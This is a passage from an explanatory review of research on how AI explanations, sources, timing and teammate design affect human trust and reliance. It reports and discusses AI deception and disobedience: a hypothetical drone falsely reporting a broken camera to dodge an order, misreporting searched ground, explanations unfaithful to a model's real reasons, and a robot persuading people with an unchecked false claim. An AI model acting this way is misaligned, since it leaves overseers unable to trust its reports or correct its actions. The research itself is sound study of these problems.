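| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first row looks odd because people agreed more with wrong answers than with correct ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Participants also didn't answer the questions themselves beforehand, so some of this agreement is coincidence.

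Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers, as they had in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with older AI. The increase was larger for correct answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as statistically significant. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and that difference was significant.

The best design depends on how often the model is wrong. In the experiment, where Theta was wrong half the time, people were right about 53 percent of the time with sources alone and 48 percent with explanations alone. If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, people would have been right about 69 percent of the time with sources alone, 72 percent with explanations alone and 74 percent with both. A designer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the explanations were the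 more useful feature, even though they made people worse at catching errors.

People clicked on a source in only 22 to 28 percent of the cases that included sources. Those who did could find out that Theta was wrong, and 45 participants wrote that they gave a different answer from Theta's when the sources contradicted it. Others took the links just as a sign of credibility, which would be dangerous if the sources were bad. The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate, but earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that chatbots sometimes invented sources.

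Twenty-eight participants said they had gone against Theta's answer when it came without an explanation, which also supports the idea that people treat explanations as a sign of competence. Explanations made people more confident in their own final answers, even when Theta was wrong. In contrast, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI advice slightly raised people's confidence, but adding an explanation did not raise it further. The results may differ because language models write fluent prose, though the tasks differed too.

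Some explanations contain contradictions that can alert people to an error. For example, one of Theta's explanations stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its own figures, about 213 million of 430 million people, put the share at about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, if a system pointed out contradictions, people would not have to find them themselves.

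Gor and colleagues looked at which features of an explanation go with correct answers and which ones people trust. Correct answers tended to come with explanations that showed coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question. The players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or used words similar to the question's. Grounding in evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. When explanations cited specific clues, teams were 12 percent more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

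This fits the account based on effort, because the players had the question in front of them and could check a cited clue at once. But Gor and colleagues observed a tournament and did not assign explanations at random, so better agents may have been more likely both to cite clues and to be right. Separating the effect of the citations from the quality of the agents would take an experiment that showed the same answers with and without citations.

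### Telling people about a model's limits

A designer could also warn people in advance where a model fails. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this with 418 members of the UK public, who rated an AI's judgments of whether skin lesions were cancerous. The study compared five introductions to the system. The most candid one showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

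Compared with an introduction that had no examples, this warning changed how people rated individual predictions, and by some measures it brought their ratings closer to the AI's actual performance. It had no reliable effect on their trust in the system overall. Showing people examples of confident or unconfident predictions made little difference. The cases people saw afterwards mattered more than any introduction.

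People's ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is not surprising, as participants did not find out which predictions were correct. Experience with feedback might still help. The study also measured only ratings, so it can't show whether a warned patient would be quicker to ignore a wrong result. The warning was about blurred photographs in general, so participants still had to notice whether the one in front of them was blurred.

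### When the stated reasons did not produce the answer

Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it describes how the system reached its answer. An explanation can be convincing, and even true, without being faithful. Kim and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation typically gives evidence that the answer is right, which may not be what led the model to it.

To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a fluent explanation for both. They found these explanations similar to what ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked it the question, so a reader could not easily tell from the text whether ChatGPT had chosen the answer itself or the researchers had supplied it.

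Other experiments have used explanations that played no part in producing the advice. In the first round of Spillner and colleagues' study, the researchers decided in advance what the AI would suggest and then looked for facts about the student that fitted it. Bansal and colleagues wrote the arguments for the law school questions themselves, with the help of a test preparation book, because they found no automatic method that produced reasonable ones. People accepted more wrong answers with these arguments than without them. An explanation can therefore increase reliance without being faithful. These experiments do not measure how often language models give unfaithful reasons in everyday use.

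When an explanation misstates the software's reasons, the damage depends on what a person uses the explanation for. Suppose the drones' software proposes searching the gully because most of the searches in its training data ended in gullies, but it displays a different reason, that the wind there will soon be too strong to fly. The coordinator checks the forecast, confirms this, and sends the drone. The explanation has worked as a justification for this route, because the wind is a good reason to go now.

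The explanation has misled her about how the software works. She now believes that the software takes wind into account, so she may trust it to keep drones out of the gully when the wind is too strong. Her trust rests partly on what Lee and See call process, meaning how the system works, and she is wrong about that. Checking more forecasts will not correct her mistake, because the forecasts are accurate.

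She would have to test the software itself. Before the search, she or the designer could vary only the wind forecast. If the software proposes the gully at every wind speed, the wind is probably not the reason.

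## Explanations from an AI teammate

Until now, the coordinator has had the final say on each route. Suppose she instead lets the drones choose their own routes and divide the hillside among themselves. At 14:10, one drone leaves the ridge for the gully without her approval. By the time she reads the explanation, the drone is halfway there, and the ground crew has skipped the ridge because she told them a drone would search it. She can call the drone back, but its move has already disrupted everyone else's plans, which she could have prevented by rejecting a proposed route.

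The explanation therefore has to help her reorganize the search as well as judge the route. She may also wonder whether the drone is still pursuing the goal she gave it, something she would seldom wonder about software that only gives advice.

### What a person needs from an AI that acts

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant monitored four software agents that looked for targets, at four levels of autonomy. At the manual level, the agents detected objects and the participant decided whether each was friendly, neutral or an enemy. At the advice level, the agents also suggested an answer. At the consent level, the agents marked the object themselves, and the participant confirmed or changed the mark. At the veto level, the participant could review and change a mark but did not have to approve it.

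The more an AI does without asking, the more the person needs to know which decisions to check before she needs a full explanation of any one of them. Suppose the agents mark 100 objects at the veto level, ten of them wrongly, and the participant has time to check 20. If she picks the 20 at random, she will find about two of the errors, however good her judgment is. If the agents flag their 20 least certain marks, and these include seven of the errors, she can correct seven. At the advice level, she would look at every object anyway, so she would have less need of the flags.

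The coordinator also has to fit her own work around the AI's. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, writes that for this, people and AI agents must be able to observe, predict and direct each other's behavior. The coordinator can observe that the drone has left the ridge. She can predict its behavior if she knows it will reach the gully at 14:20 and won't return before dusk. She can direct it if she has a way to send it back.

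Lyons and colleagues describe an Air Force system, IMPACT, that gives an operator this kind of control over several unmanned vehicles. The operator chooses a "play" that specifies the mission's goal, and software agents work out how the vehicles will achieve it. The operator can change any part of the play while it is running, and the agents reassign the vehicles to fit. With this control, an explanation is still useful after a drone has set off because the coordinator can act on it.

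In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) argue that robots should give their human teammates information about all three of Lee and See's grounds for trust: purpose, process and performance. In one of their examples, a factory robot states that it can lift parts of up to 10 kilograms but cannot sense whether a person is in its workspace. Someone who only took the robot's advice would hardly need to know the second fact, but a person working beside the robot could be injured if they didn't know it. Sanneman and Shah also distinguish how well a robot does its task from how well it explains what it does. A robot may classify objects accurately but give a poor account of what led to a classification or when it is likely to fail. Its teammates would then be right to trust its classifications more than its explanations.

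### Judging intentions as well as skill

Many studies of automation examine only whether people think a system can do its job. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that trust between people covers more than ability. In the model they describe, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, people also judge benevolence (whether the other party means to act in their interest) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles they share). The coordinator might think the drones fly superbly but doubt their benevolence if they seem to put reducing motor wear ahead of the search. She might doubt their integrity if they report a slope as searched after flying over it too high to see anyone.

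It isn't obvious that software has intentions to judge. Tielman and colleagues describe one way around this problem, which is to treat trust as a belief that the other party will keep to a contract. With an AI system, the contract implies an obligation on the developer, so if the coordinator trusts the drones to act in good faith, she is partly trusting the company that made them.

People react to more than an AI teammate's skill. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, teams of two people and one AI carried out three missions. The AI acted either ethically or unethically, and the researchers measured trust in each teammate after every mission. Unethical actions significantly affected nearly all the trust measures, which included how much people monitored the AI, their confidence in it and their fear of it.

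An explanation gives people evidence about a teammate's intentions, which can raise or lower trust. In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024), 156 people saw scenarios in which a human or AI teammate either explained its actions or did not. Explanations raised trust in an AI that had disobeyed an order but lowered trust in an AI that had lied.

One plausible reason is that people use an explanation to predict what the AI will do next. Suppose a drone ignores an order to return because its camera has picked up a red jacket in the gully. The reason shows that it is still looking for the hiker, and the coordinator can see on her map where it has gone. Suppose instead that the drone falsely reported a damaged camera to avoid being sent to the ridge. If it explains that this was for the good of the search, she learns that it will send false reports whenever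 its software calculates that they help. She can't see a false report on the map, so she now has reason to doubt the battery readings and positions she uses to supervise the drone.

Other evidence suggests that people don't reject all deception by an AI. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction (2024)* cites studies by Chakraborti and Kambhampati in which lay people were open to an agent deceiving its teammates if this was guaranteed to help the team. Nobody can give the coordinator that guarantee, because a drone with better sensors than hers may still lack something she knows. The book suggests that people could judge an AI more harshly for a lie that went wrong than for an unintentional mistake.

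Whether either change in trust is appropriate depends on how reliable the AI is. If an AI has lied, its reports are less reliable than they seemed, so a loss of trust may be justified. The gain after disobedience is harder to judge. If the red jacket was really a rock, a persuasive explanation of the drone's reasoning would raise the coordinator's trust when it should fall.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience (2025)* argues that people may lose trust in an AI whose disobedience contradicts their intuition, even if the outcome is good. The paper allows disobedience only if the AI and its teammates share the same objectives, designers clearly define where the AI may act alone, and people keep ultimate control. An explanation can make disobedience less surprising, but it can't replace these conditions.

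*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams (2023)* reports a survey of subject-matter experts on what would make them trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. Respondents thought that meaningful explanations would promote trust and that actions that surprised or confused the human members would harm it. One respondent would trust the agent less if it acted without permission, and wanted a human involved in every decision that could lead to injury or death. A good reason for disobeying might do little to reassure that person. Zhang and colleagues found that participants' gender and ethical framework affected how they saw the AI, so an average effect on trust may not hold for a particular coordinator.

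### The Delft studies of interdependence and autonomy

Verhagen's dissertation examines how people's needs change with the AI's autonomy and with interdependence, or how much team members depend on each other. It uses "transparency" to mean disclosing information ("leaving the ridge"), which is narrower than the SAT model's use of the term, and "explainability" to mean clarifying that information ("because the wind in the gully is rising").

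Verhagen describes four degrees of interdependence, which the search can illustrate. In the first, the drones and the ground crew search separate areas without any contact. In the second, the crew has to wait for a drone to finish before starting. In the third, they take turns on the same slope, and in the fourth, they search it at the same time. The crew needs only the drones' results in the first case and a reliable finishing time in the second. In the fourth, the crew needs to know continually where the drones are going.

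Verhagen tested the effects of interdependence in a simple two-dimensional computer world, where a person and a rule-based agent searched for and rescued victims and communicated by chat. Some obstacles could make the two depend on each other because neither could remove them alone. The experiments showed that interdependence influences how transparency and explanations affect the team.

*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* reports one of these experiments, in which people worked with an agent called RescueBot. Adapting the content of RescueBot's messages had no large effect, though the researchers suggest that other ways of adapting them might. The task also limits what we can learn from the experiment, because RescueBot needed the person's help with some of the work, while the person could do all of it alone. The coordinator can't see into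 the gully without a drone, so she has more to lose than the participants did if she misunderstands it.

Another of Verhagen's experiments examined trust calibration directly. In the dissertation, Verhagen describes the results as "first evidence" that interdependence influences calibration. They suggested that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they and the agent act jointly. A plausible reason is that joint work gives people evidence that a report leaves out. If the coordinator flies one drone along the gully while the agent's drone searches beside it, she can see which bushes the agent misses, whereas a report of "nothing found" from an agent searching alone doesn't show her whether the search was careful. A short period of joint work at the start of a search might therefore calibrate her trust better than an explanation would, although it would take time from the search.

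Autonomy raises a further problem in moral decisions, such as which of two victims to rescue first. Verhagen uses the idea of meaningful human control, which requires people to remain in control of an AI's behavior and morally responsible for it. In an experiment on such decisions, people preferred to be more involved rather than give the agent more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences.

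An explanation can also make a person think about the consequences of a decision, which is a different benefit from better-calibrated trust. This helps if she can still change the decision. But if the agent has already acted, or leaves her five seconds to object, she may feel responsible for an outcome she had no real chance to prevent.

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* considers teams in which tasks pass between a robot and its operator. The team must decide in advance who transfers control of what, when, why and to whom. The robot should explain the moral context, its non-moral decisions, and why it has kept a task or handed it over. For example, it might tell the operator that it has found two victims, that it can reach only one before the fire does, and that it is leaving the choice to her. Too much information could reduce her situation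 awareness, and too little could lead her to over-rely or under-rely on the robot. The explanation could also bias her choice, for instance if it described only one victim's injuries.

Firefighters already use robots, though mostly as tools. In May 2025, a fire brigade in the Dutch region of Limburg-Noord sent a remotely steered robot into a burning store that hazardous substances had made too dangerous for people to enter. Steering such a robot adds to the operator's work and becomes harder when smoke blocks the camera. Verhagen's research therefore produced TEAMS, a system designed with the Rotterdam fire brigade in which the robot proposes its next destination, explains the choice and drives there itself.

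People without firefighting experience tried TEAMS in simulated firefighting tasks and described the experience in interviews, while others rated videos of the system. One firefighting expert also compared videos of TEAMS with videos of remote steering. Verhagen concludes that TEAMS can address the difficulty of steering by camera in poor visibility, but needs operator training, further refinement and better software. One expert's opinion of videos can reveal obvious flaws, but is weak evidence of how a crew would use the robot in a fire.

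### How closely the experiments resemble real teams

The experiments on AI teammates differ from real work in several ways. In the study of unethical teammates, a person working for the researchers played the AI. This let the researchers control what the AI did, but a person may respond to the unexpected more sensibly than software would. In Verhagen's experiments, the agents were rule-based, most participants were laypeople, and each participant worked with a single agent. Domain experts did help to design and evaluate the simulations.

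Zhang and colleagues' participants judged scenarios rather than working with an AI. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents (2026)* uses a similar design. Participants learn what a system did in a given situation, receive a full explanation, a contrastive one (why the system did this instead of something else) or none, and then rate their trust in the system. Scenarios are good for comparing explanations because everyone sees the same events. They also let researchers study lies and disobedience without arranging a real betrayal. But participants have nothing at stake and no decision to make about the system. Zhang and colleagues' result is therefore reasonable evidence about how people judge an AI that lies, but much weaker evidence about whether a coordinator would ground a drone that had lied to her.

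Simulators can come closer to an operator's work. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, compared types of explanation in a simulator where the situation changed as people worked. They measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Measuring all of these in the same people is useful because someone may prefer one explanation but perform better with another, as happened with the designs that forced people to think first.

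In a related spaceflight task, an AI helped people diagnose spacecraft faults. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* found that people did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and that advanced explanations particularly improved their performance in those cases. However, this AI only gave advice. A person whose teammate is already moving may have no time to read a long explanation, even in the uncertain situations where it would help most.

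Experiments with one person and one agent also leave out what teammates tell each other. For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams that included AI. They found that trust or distrust of an AI teammate can spread through a team, especially when it comes from someone the others trust. If the leader of the ground crew tells everyone that drone 3 is useless, the crew may ignore its sightings however well it explains them. The drone's explanations may therefore need to reach the crew as well as the coordinator.

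Short tasks also miss slower changes. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teaming, describes drone experiments in which people became more comfortable relying on an autonomous drone over time. It also cites a warning, similar to the automation conundrum, that people may catch fewer failures as autonomy increases. An hour-long experiment can't show whether people gradually stop reading a drone's explanations, the way they may with a coding agent's permission requests.

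### Whether "teammate" is the right model

One clear advantage of calling an AI a teammate is that it makes designers ask who depends on whom. Tielman and colleagues add that trust in a team has to go both ways, while most studies consider only people's trust in the AI. A drone that hands over a decision needs to estimate whether the coordinator has seen the message and has time to respond. A designer who thinks of the drone as a tool could easily overlook this.

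The disadvantage of the word "teammate" is that it may encourage people to treat a machine's reasons like a colleague's. A colleague who says the gully is safe usually knows what the coordinator means by "safe" and will have to answer for being wrong, but the drone's software may produce the same sentence without that knowledge or accountability.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming (2026)* proposes that people should act as "handlers" of autonomous systems whose workings they can't see. It argues that trust has never required transparency, since people trust each other without it, and that explanations can't solve the problem of trust because people must first trust the explanations. An AI that gives no explanations might sometimes seem more trustworthy, because users may take the lack of them as an honest sign that they have to judge some things for themselves.

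People could work with an AI teammate that can't explain its actions much as a handler works with a search dog. The dog can't explain why it has headed into a gully, but the handler knows from long training how it behaves when it has found a scent. The handler decides whether to follow and remains responsible for the search.

The argument about missing explanations is plausible, because explanations have often led people to accept wrong advice. But leaving out explanations helps only if people respond by checking the AI's work. If the coordinator takes a lack of explanation as a sign of the drone's competence, she will check less and trust it more than she should. The comparison with dogs also has limits. A dog's habits change slowly, while a software update can change how every drone behaves overnight. A handler usually watches one dog closely, but the coordinator has several drones in the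 air. Unlike with dogs, though, what she learns about one drone should apply to all those with the same software and equipment.

The team model is better for working out what information the coordinator, the crew and the drones need from each other, while the handler model is better for deciding who is responsible. Research on robots gives some support for keeping a person in that role. According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, effective teaming in these studies depended less on making robots as independent as possible than on keeping a meaningful role for people. The drones could, for example, divide the hillside among themselves while the coordinator decides when to stop searching an area. She should know before the search begins that this decision is hers.

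## When to explain

The coordinator read the drone's reason for leaving the ridge when the drone was already halfway to the gully. Getting the explanation earlier or later would have left her with different options.

| When | For example | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | A briefing covers how the software weighs wind against the last phone signal | Decide which moves will need her approval |
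| Before the action | At 14:09, the drone reports that it will leave the ridge because the wind is rising | Stop it |
| During the action | At 14:15, the map shows the drone's path and the reason for it | Call it back, or send the crew to the ridge |
| Right after | At 14:20, the drone reports that it has reached the gully, and why it went | Adjust the rest of the search |
| At a later review | In the evening, she goes through the day's flights and how they turned out | Change the settings, or her own habits |

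Experiments on timing mostly measure how much people say they trust the system or how useful they find its explanations. They rarely measure whether people relied on the system at the right times, so there is better evidence about which timing people like than about which timing helps them judge when to rely on the system.

### Before the task

The main advantage of a briefing is that the coordinator has time to listen. Busy operators have little attention to spare for live explanations. Some human factors researchers therefore propose "displacing" transparency to another time, such as a planning session or debriefing, or to another place, such as the screen of a deputy who has no drones to supervise.

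Planning also gives people time to experiment. If the coordinator has varied the wind forecast the evening before and seen which forecasts make the software avoid the gully, the single word "wind" beside a changed route might be enough to explain the change during the search. She would be unlikely to learn the software's limits from messages that arrive while she is busy, because people with no attention to spare learn and remember little about how a system works.

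Training can cover a system's weaknesses as well as its methods. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, studied trust-calibration training with 30 teams. In principle, such training could change how people interpret a failure. If the coordinator already knows that the software misjudges wind in narrow valleys, a bad route in a valley gives her no new reason to doubt the drones in open country. Steady trust after a failure would not by itself show that the training worked, though, because people may be ignoring failures. A good test would check whether trained teams rely on the system less where it is weak and just as much where it is strong.

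A briefing can't include facts that don't exist yet, such as the wind at 14:45. It can also go out of date when the software changes. People still have to recognize the situations it warned them about, as the participants who were warned about blurred photographs of skin lesions had to. The coordinator will therefore still need some information during the search.

### Before or after a maneuver

The most direct comparisons of explanations given before and after an action come from studies of automated driving. *Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du et al., 2018) reported preliminary results from eight people, and *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel et al., 2019) reported results from 32. Both papers come from the same group and describe the same four conditions, so the second is probably the finished version of the first, and the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

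Participants sat in a real car surrounded by screens and took four simulated self-driving trips of six to eight minutes each. Every drive included three unexpected events, such as a police vehicle approaching from behind. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained each maneuver seven seconds beforehand ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."), and on a third, within a second afterwards ("Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."). On the remaining drive, it explained what it intended to do and then asked for permission.

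Among the first eight people, trust averaged 5.9 when the car explained beforehand and 5.6 in each of the other conditions. Workload was lowest when the car explained beforehand, at 16.6, and highest when it asked permission, at 25.6. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Haspiel and colleagues drew no conclusions from them.

With 32 people, the difference in trust became significant. Participants trusted the car more when it explained beforehand than in any of the other three conditions. Average trust across the "before" and "after" drives was no higher than with no explanation, although Du and colleagues had expected any explanation to raise trust by reducing uncertainty. Perhaps the later explanation reduced little uncertainty because the driver had already seen the car change lanes. Neither anxiety nor workload differed measurably between the conditions.

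Asking for permission had mixed effects. Participants rated a car that asked as less intelligent than one that explained and then acted, and they trusted it less on the questionnaire. But when they ranked the four drives by trust at the end, they put the permission drive about level with the "before" drive and ahead of the "after" drive. The Army aviators described earlier clearly did better when they could choose whether to hand over work. The results may differ because the aviators were deciding about their own tasks, while the drivers had to approve obviously sensible actions, such as pulling over for an emergency vehicle, which made being asked mostly a chore.

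These results do not show that early explanations calibrate trust. The car always acted reasonably, and the researchers had told participants that it could handle all driving situations as well as the average human driver. Higher trust may therefore have been appropriate, but the experiment didn't test whether explaining a foolish maneuver seven seconds beforehand would have raised trust just as much. Participants also couldn't take over, so their only decision was whether to give permission when the car asked for it.

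The events also differed between conditions. The "after" drive included a truck that stopped abruptly, while on the "before" drive the car slowed behind an oversized vehicle. Some of the difference in trust could therefore come from the truck rather than the timing of the explanations. Swapping the events between conditions would have removed this doubt.

Du and colleagues see the same pattern in four earlier driving experiments. In three of them, the car explained beforehand, and people responded well. In the fourth, by Körber and colleagues, the car asked the driver to take over and explained why only afterwards, and trust did not measurably rise. However, according to Du and colleagues' summary, only one of the three experiments with early explanations measured trust, which weakens the support for this pattern. The other two measured things like anxiety and whether people liked the car.

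Körber and colleagues' late explanations did make drivers feel they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. An explanation that improves someone's mental model has partly succeeded, even if their trust stays the same.

Early explanations can also do harm. In a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues, the car gave every explanation before it acted. People drove most safely when the car explained both how it was acting and why, and least safely when it explained only how. The coordinator might have a similar problem if a drone announced "turning east" without a reason, because she would have to work out the reason while the drone was turning.

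### How much warning people need

The researchers chose seven seconds, and neither driving paper tested other intervals. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues measured how quickly people can respond to a very short message. Their 17 participants played a game with distractions, in which they had to collect coins of whatever color a brief cue named. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the cue, close to the three-second window the team had predicted from a model of attention.

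The experiment measured reaction time and workload, so it can't show whether well-timed explanations improve trust, but it does suggest a rough minimum for how far in advance they should come. If a drone announced its turn three seconds ahead, the coordinator might have time to respond to a command as simple as a color, but not to decide whether the turn was a good idea. To judge "leaving the ridge because of wind", she has to read the message, check the forecast, and remember where the ground crew is. That could easily take 20 seconds, or longer if she is on the radio. A designer would need to measure this time with working coordinators.

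A drone can't always give that much warning. If a gust pushes it toward a cliff, it should move at once and explain later. But the wind in the gully had been rising for half an hour, so the software could have warned her about the move well before 14:10.

### Interrupting a task in progress

Software that sends a search coordinator new route proposals all afternoon could justify each one or only some. If it never justifies them, she may reject good routes that look strange, but if it always does, she may stop reading, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done with permission requests. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for choosing when to justify a proposal. The rule uses value-of-information theory, which designers usually apply to decide whether a machine should interrupt a person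 with a question, to decide whether it should interrupt with a justification.

They developed the rule for a game in which a person searches a maze for buried treasure with the help of drones. The drones fly over the maze and take unreliable readings. The software uses these to update a map of where treasure is likely to be, then recommends a path to the player. The path changes as the map does, so the player may suddenly see a recommendation that contradicts the last one.

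The rule compares two plans. One is the best plan for the player according to the software's current map. The other is the plan the software thinks the player has in mind. The plans can differ in how much reward they promise and in where they lead, so the rule measures two gaps:

D = the difference between the reward the software expects from its plan and the reward the player expects from theirs

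T = the difference between the software's recommended path and the path the player expects

If the player expects to find three treasures and the software's new plan should yield four, D is 1. D would also be 1 if the new plan should yield only two, because the formula ignores the sign of the difference.

The software calculates T by adding up the weights of the squares that lie on only one of the two paths. Nearby squares have larger weights because people care more about actions close to them. Each weight is a fixed fraction raised to the power of the square's distance from the player. If the fraction is 0.8, a square one step away has a weight of 0.8, one five steps away 0.33, and one ten steps away 0.11. A change of direction at the next corner therefore raises T much more than the same change at the far end of the maze.

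The value of a justification, V, is the largest of three quantities:

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

The Greek letters are weights that the designer sets. The software gives a justification only if V is greater than C, the penalty for interrupting the player. Because the formula takes the largest quantity, a big gap of either kind can trigger a justification by itself, while the combined term covers cases where both gaps are moderate. The following table uses the illustrative values α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.6, κ = 0.4 and C = 1.5.

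| Change in the recommendation | D | T | αD | βT | γD + κT | V | Justify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different path and reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 | No |
| Very different path, one more treasure | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Very different path, same reward | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 1.75 | Yes |
| Same path, two more treasures | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | Yes |
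| Moderate change in both | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.72 | 1.72 | Yes |

In the third row, only the path term exceeds the cost. The player gains nothing by switching but would probably wonder why the software's choice changed. In the last row, neither gap is large enough to trigger a justification by itself, but the combined term is.

The fourth row shows a weakness in the rule, which interrupts the player with a justification even though they are already on the right path and it can't change what they do. V measures how far the two plans differ, not how much an explanation would improve the player's decision. A larger difference often means an explanation would help more, but a surprised player who would have followed the advice anyway gains little from hearing the reasons.

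The result also depends heavily on C. If C were 3 instead of 1.5, the software would stay silent in all five cases. Luebbers and colleagues recommend tuning C separately for each kind of task and means of communication. For the coordinator, it should probably also vary within the task, since an interruption is more disruptive when she is directing the crew across a scree slope than when she is waiting for a drone to land.

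### Guessing what the person expects

The rule's weakest point is that the software has to guess what the person expects. Luebbers and colleagues assume that people still have in mind the last recommendation they received and want to maximize the reward as they understand it. This is reasonable in the game, where players learn about the likely reward only from the drones, but less so for the coordinator, who also hears from the ground crew, the police and the hiker's family.

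She may also miss a message. Suppose the software recommends the gully at 14:00 while she is on the radio, and at 14:05 recommends a slightly different route through the gully. Compared with the 14:00 message, D is 0.2 and T is 0.5, so V is 0.32 and the software gives no justification. But she still expects the drone to search the ridge. If the gaps between her expectation and the new route are D = 1 and T = 4, V should have been 2.2, and she needed a justification. Conversely, if the crew has just told her about the wind, the software may interrupt her to explain a change she was about to make herself.

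Even with a better guess, the rule would trigger explanations only for advice that surprises people, but people also need help with bad advice they don't find surprising. If the software has relied all afternoon on a signal from the wrong phone, and the coordinator trusts the signal too, the two plans agree. D and T are then both zero, and the software never gives the reason that might have let her spot the mistake. Luebbers and colleagues suggest that justification is unnecessary when people generally accept a robot's recommendations without scrutiny, but these people may be over-relying on the advice. A designer could add a separate trigger for signs of over-reliance, if the software had some way to detect them.

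### The ten-person test

Luebbers and colleagues tested the timing rule with ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction, who watched videos of three 21-turn games. The software justified its recommendation on every turn in one game, every four turns (five times) in another, and when the rule called for it (also five times) in the third. The video paused whenever the software could offer a justification, and the students rated how useful one would be at that point, from 1 to 5.

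The average rating was 2.34 for every turn, 2.74 for the fixed interval and 4.16 for the rule. The software gave the same number of justifications under the fixed interval and the rule, so students seem to have valued the moments that the rule picked, and not just fewer interruptions. Ratings also varied less under the rule (standard deviation 0.74) than under the fixed interval (1.31).

We would expect the low rating for every turn if most turns needed no justification. If five moments in that game were as good as those the rule picked, the other 16 would have averaged only about 1.8.

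This evidence is encouraging but limited. The students weren't playing, so interruptions couldn't disrupt their game, and they were experts in the kind of system they were judging. Usefulness ratings also don't measure trust or reliance. People might find a justification useful because it helped them decide, or because it reassured them about a recommendation they should have questioned. The researchers' larger experiment, with 91 players, used the same timing rule for everyone and varied only the content of the justifications, so it didn't test whether the rule improves decisions. To test that, researchers would have to assign players to different timing rules, include some bad recommendations, and count how many good and bad ones the players followed.

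### After a mistake

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, found that it worked better for a robot to wait before explaining a mistake, although people usually expect each other to explain immediately. Participants followed a robot through a simulated office on a computer to a meeting room. The robot either went straight there or took a roundabout route through another room. When a fire alarm then sounded, participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or choose their own way, and most of those who didn't follow it took a nearby exit with a standard sign.

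In the emergency, 71 percent of participants followed the robot if it had earlier gone straight to the meeting room, but only 24 percent did if it had taken a roundabout route and made no attempt to regain their trust.

The robot tried to repair trust with an apology ("I'm very sorry it took so long to get here.") or a promise to be a better guide. Both significantly increased the number of people who followed it when it waited until the alarm, but neither did when it came right after the roundabout route. *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) gives the combined figures for this earlier experiment: 40 percent followed the robot after an immediate apology or promise, and 79 percent after one during the emergency. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, because only the promise's results differed significantly between the two moments.

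Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "this time" works better than one about "next time" because it concerns a decision the person is facing, and there may be no next time. The later message could also have worked just by drawing attention to the robot, so the researchers showed some participants an empty speech bubble during the emergency. This did not make them significantly more likely to follow the robot, though attention may still matter when there is something to read. In a follow-up experiment, *When Should a Robot Apologize* again found that the delayed message worked better, and that attention seemed to strongly influence whether people followed the robot. Without an emergency, people's choices looked about as random as a coin toss.

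Robinette and colleagues excluded 29 percent of participants for failing a check on whether they remembered the robot's message. People who had seen no message could hardly fail that check, so the remaining groups were not fully comparable. The results apply best to people who pay attention, but someone in a real fire might miss the message.

A bigger problem with treating these results as advice is that the experiment shows when a message can restore reliance, but not when doing so is a good idea. After a late apology or promise, people followed the robot at about the same rate as those who had never seen it make a mistake, even though it had given no evidence that it would guide them better. A third message, "This exit is closer," also worked, but the exit was about as far away as the marked one, and participants accepted the claim without checking it. Nobody came to harm in the simulation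 by following the robot, but the same message would presumably have been just as persuasive from a robot heading for a blocked exit.

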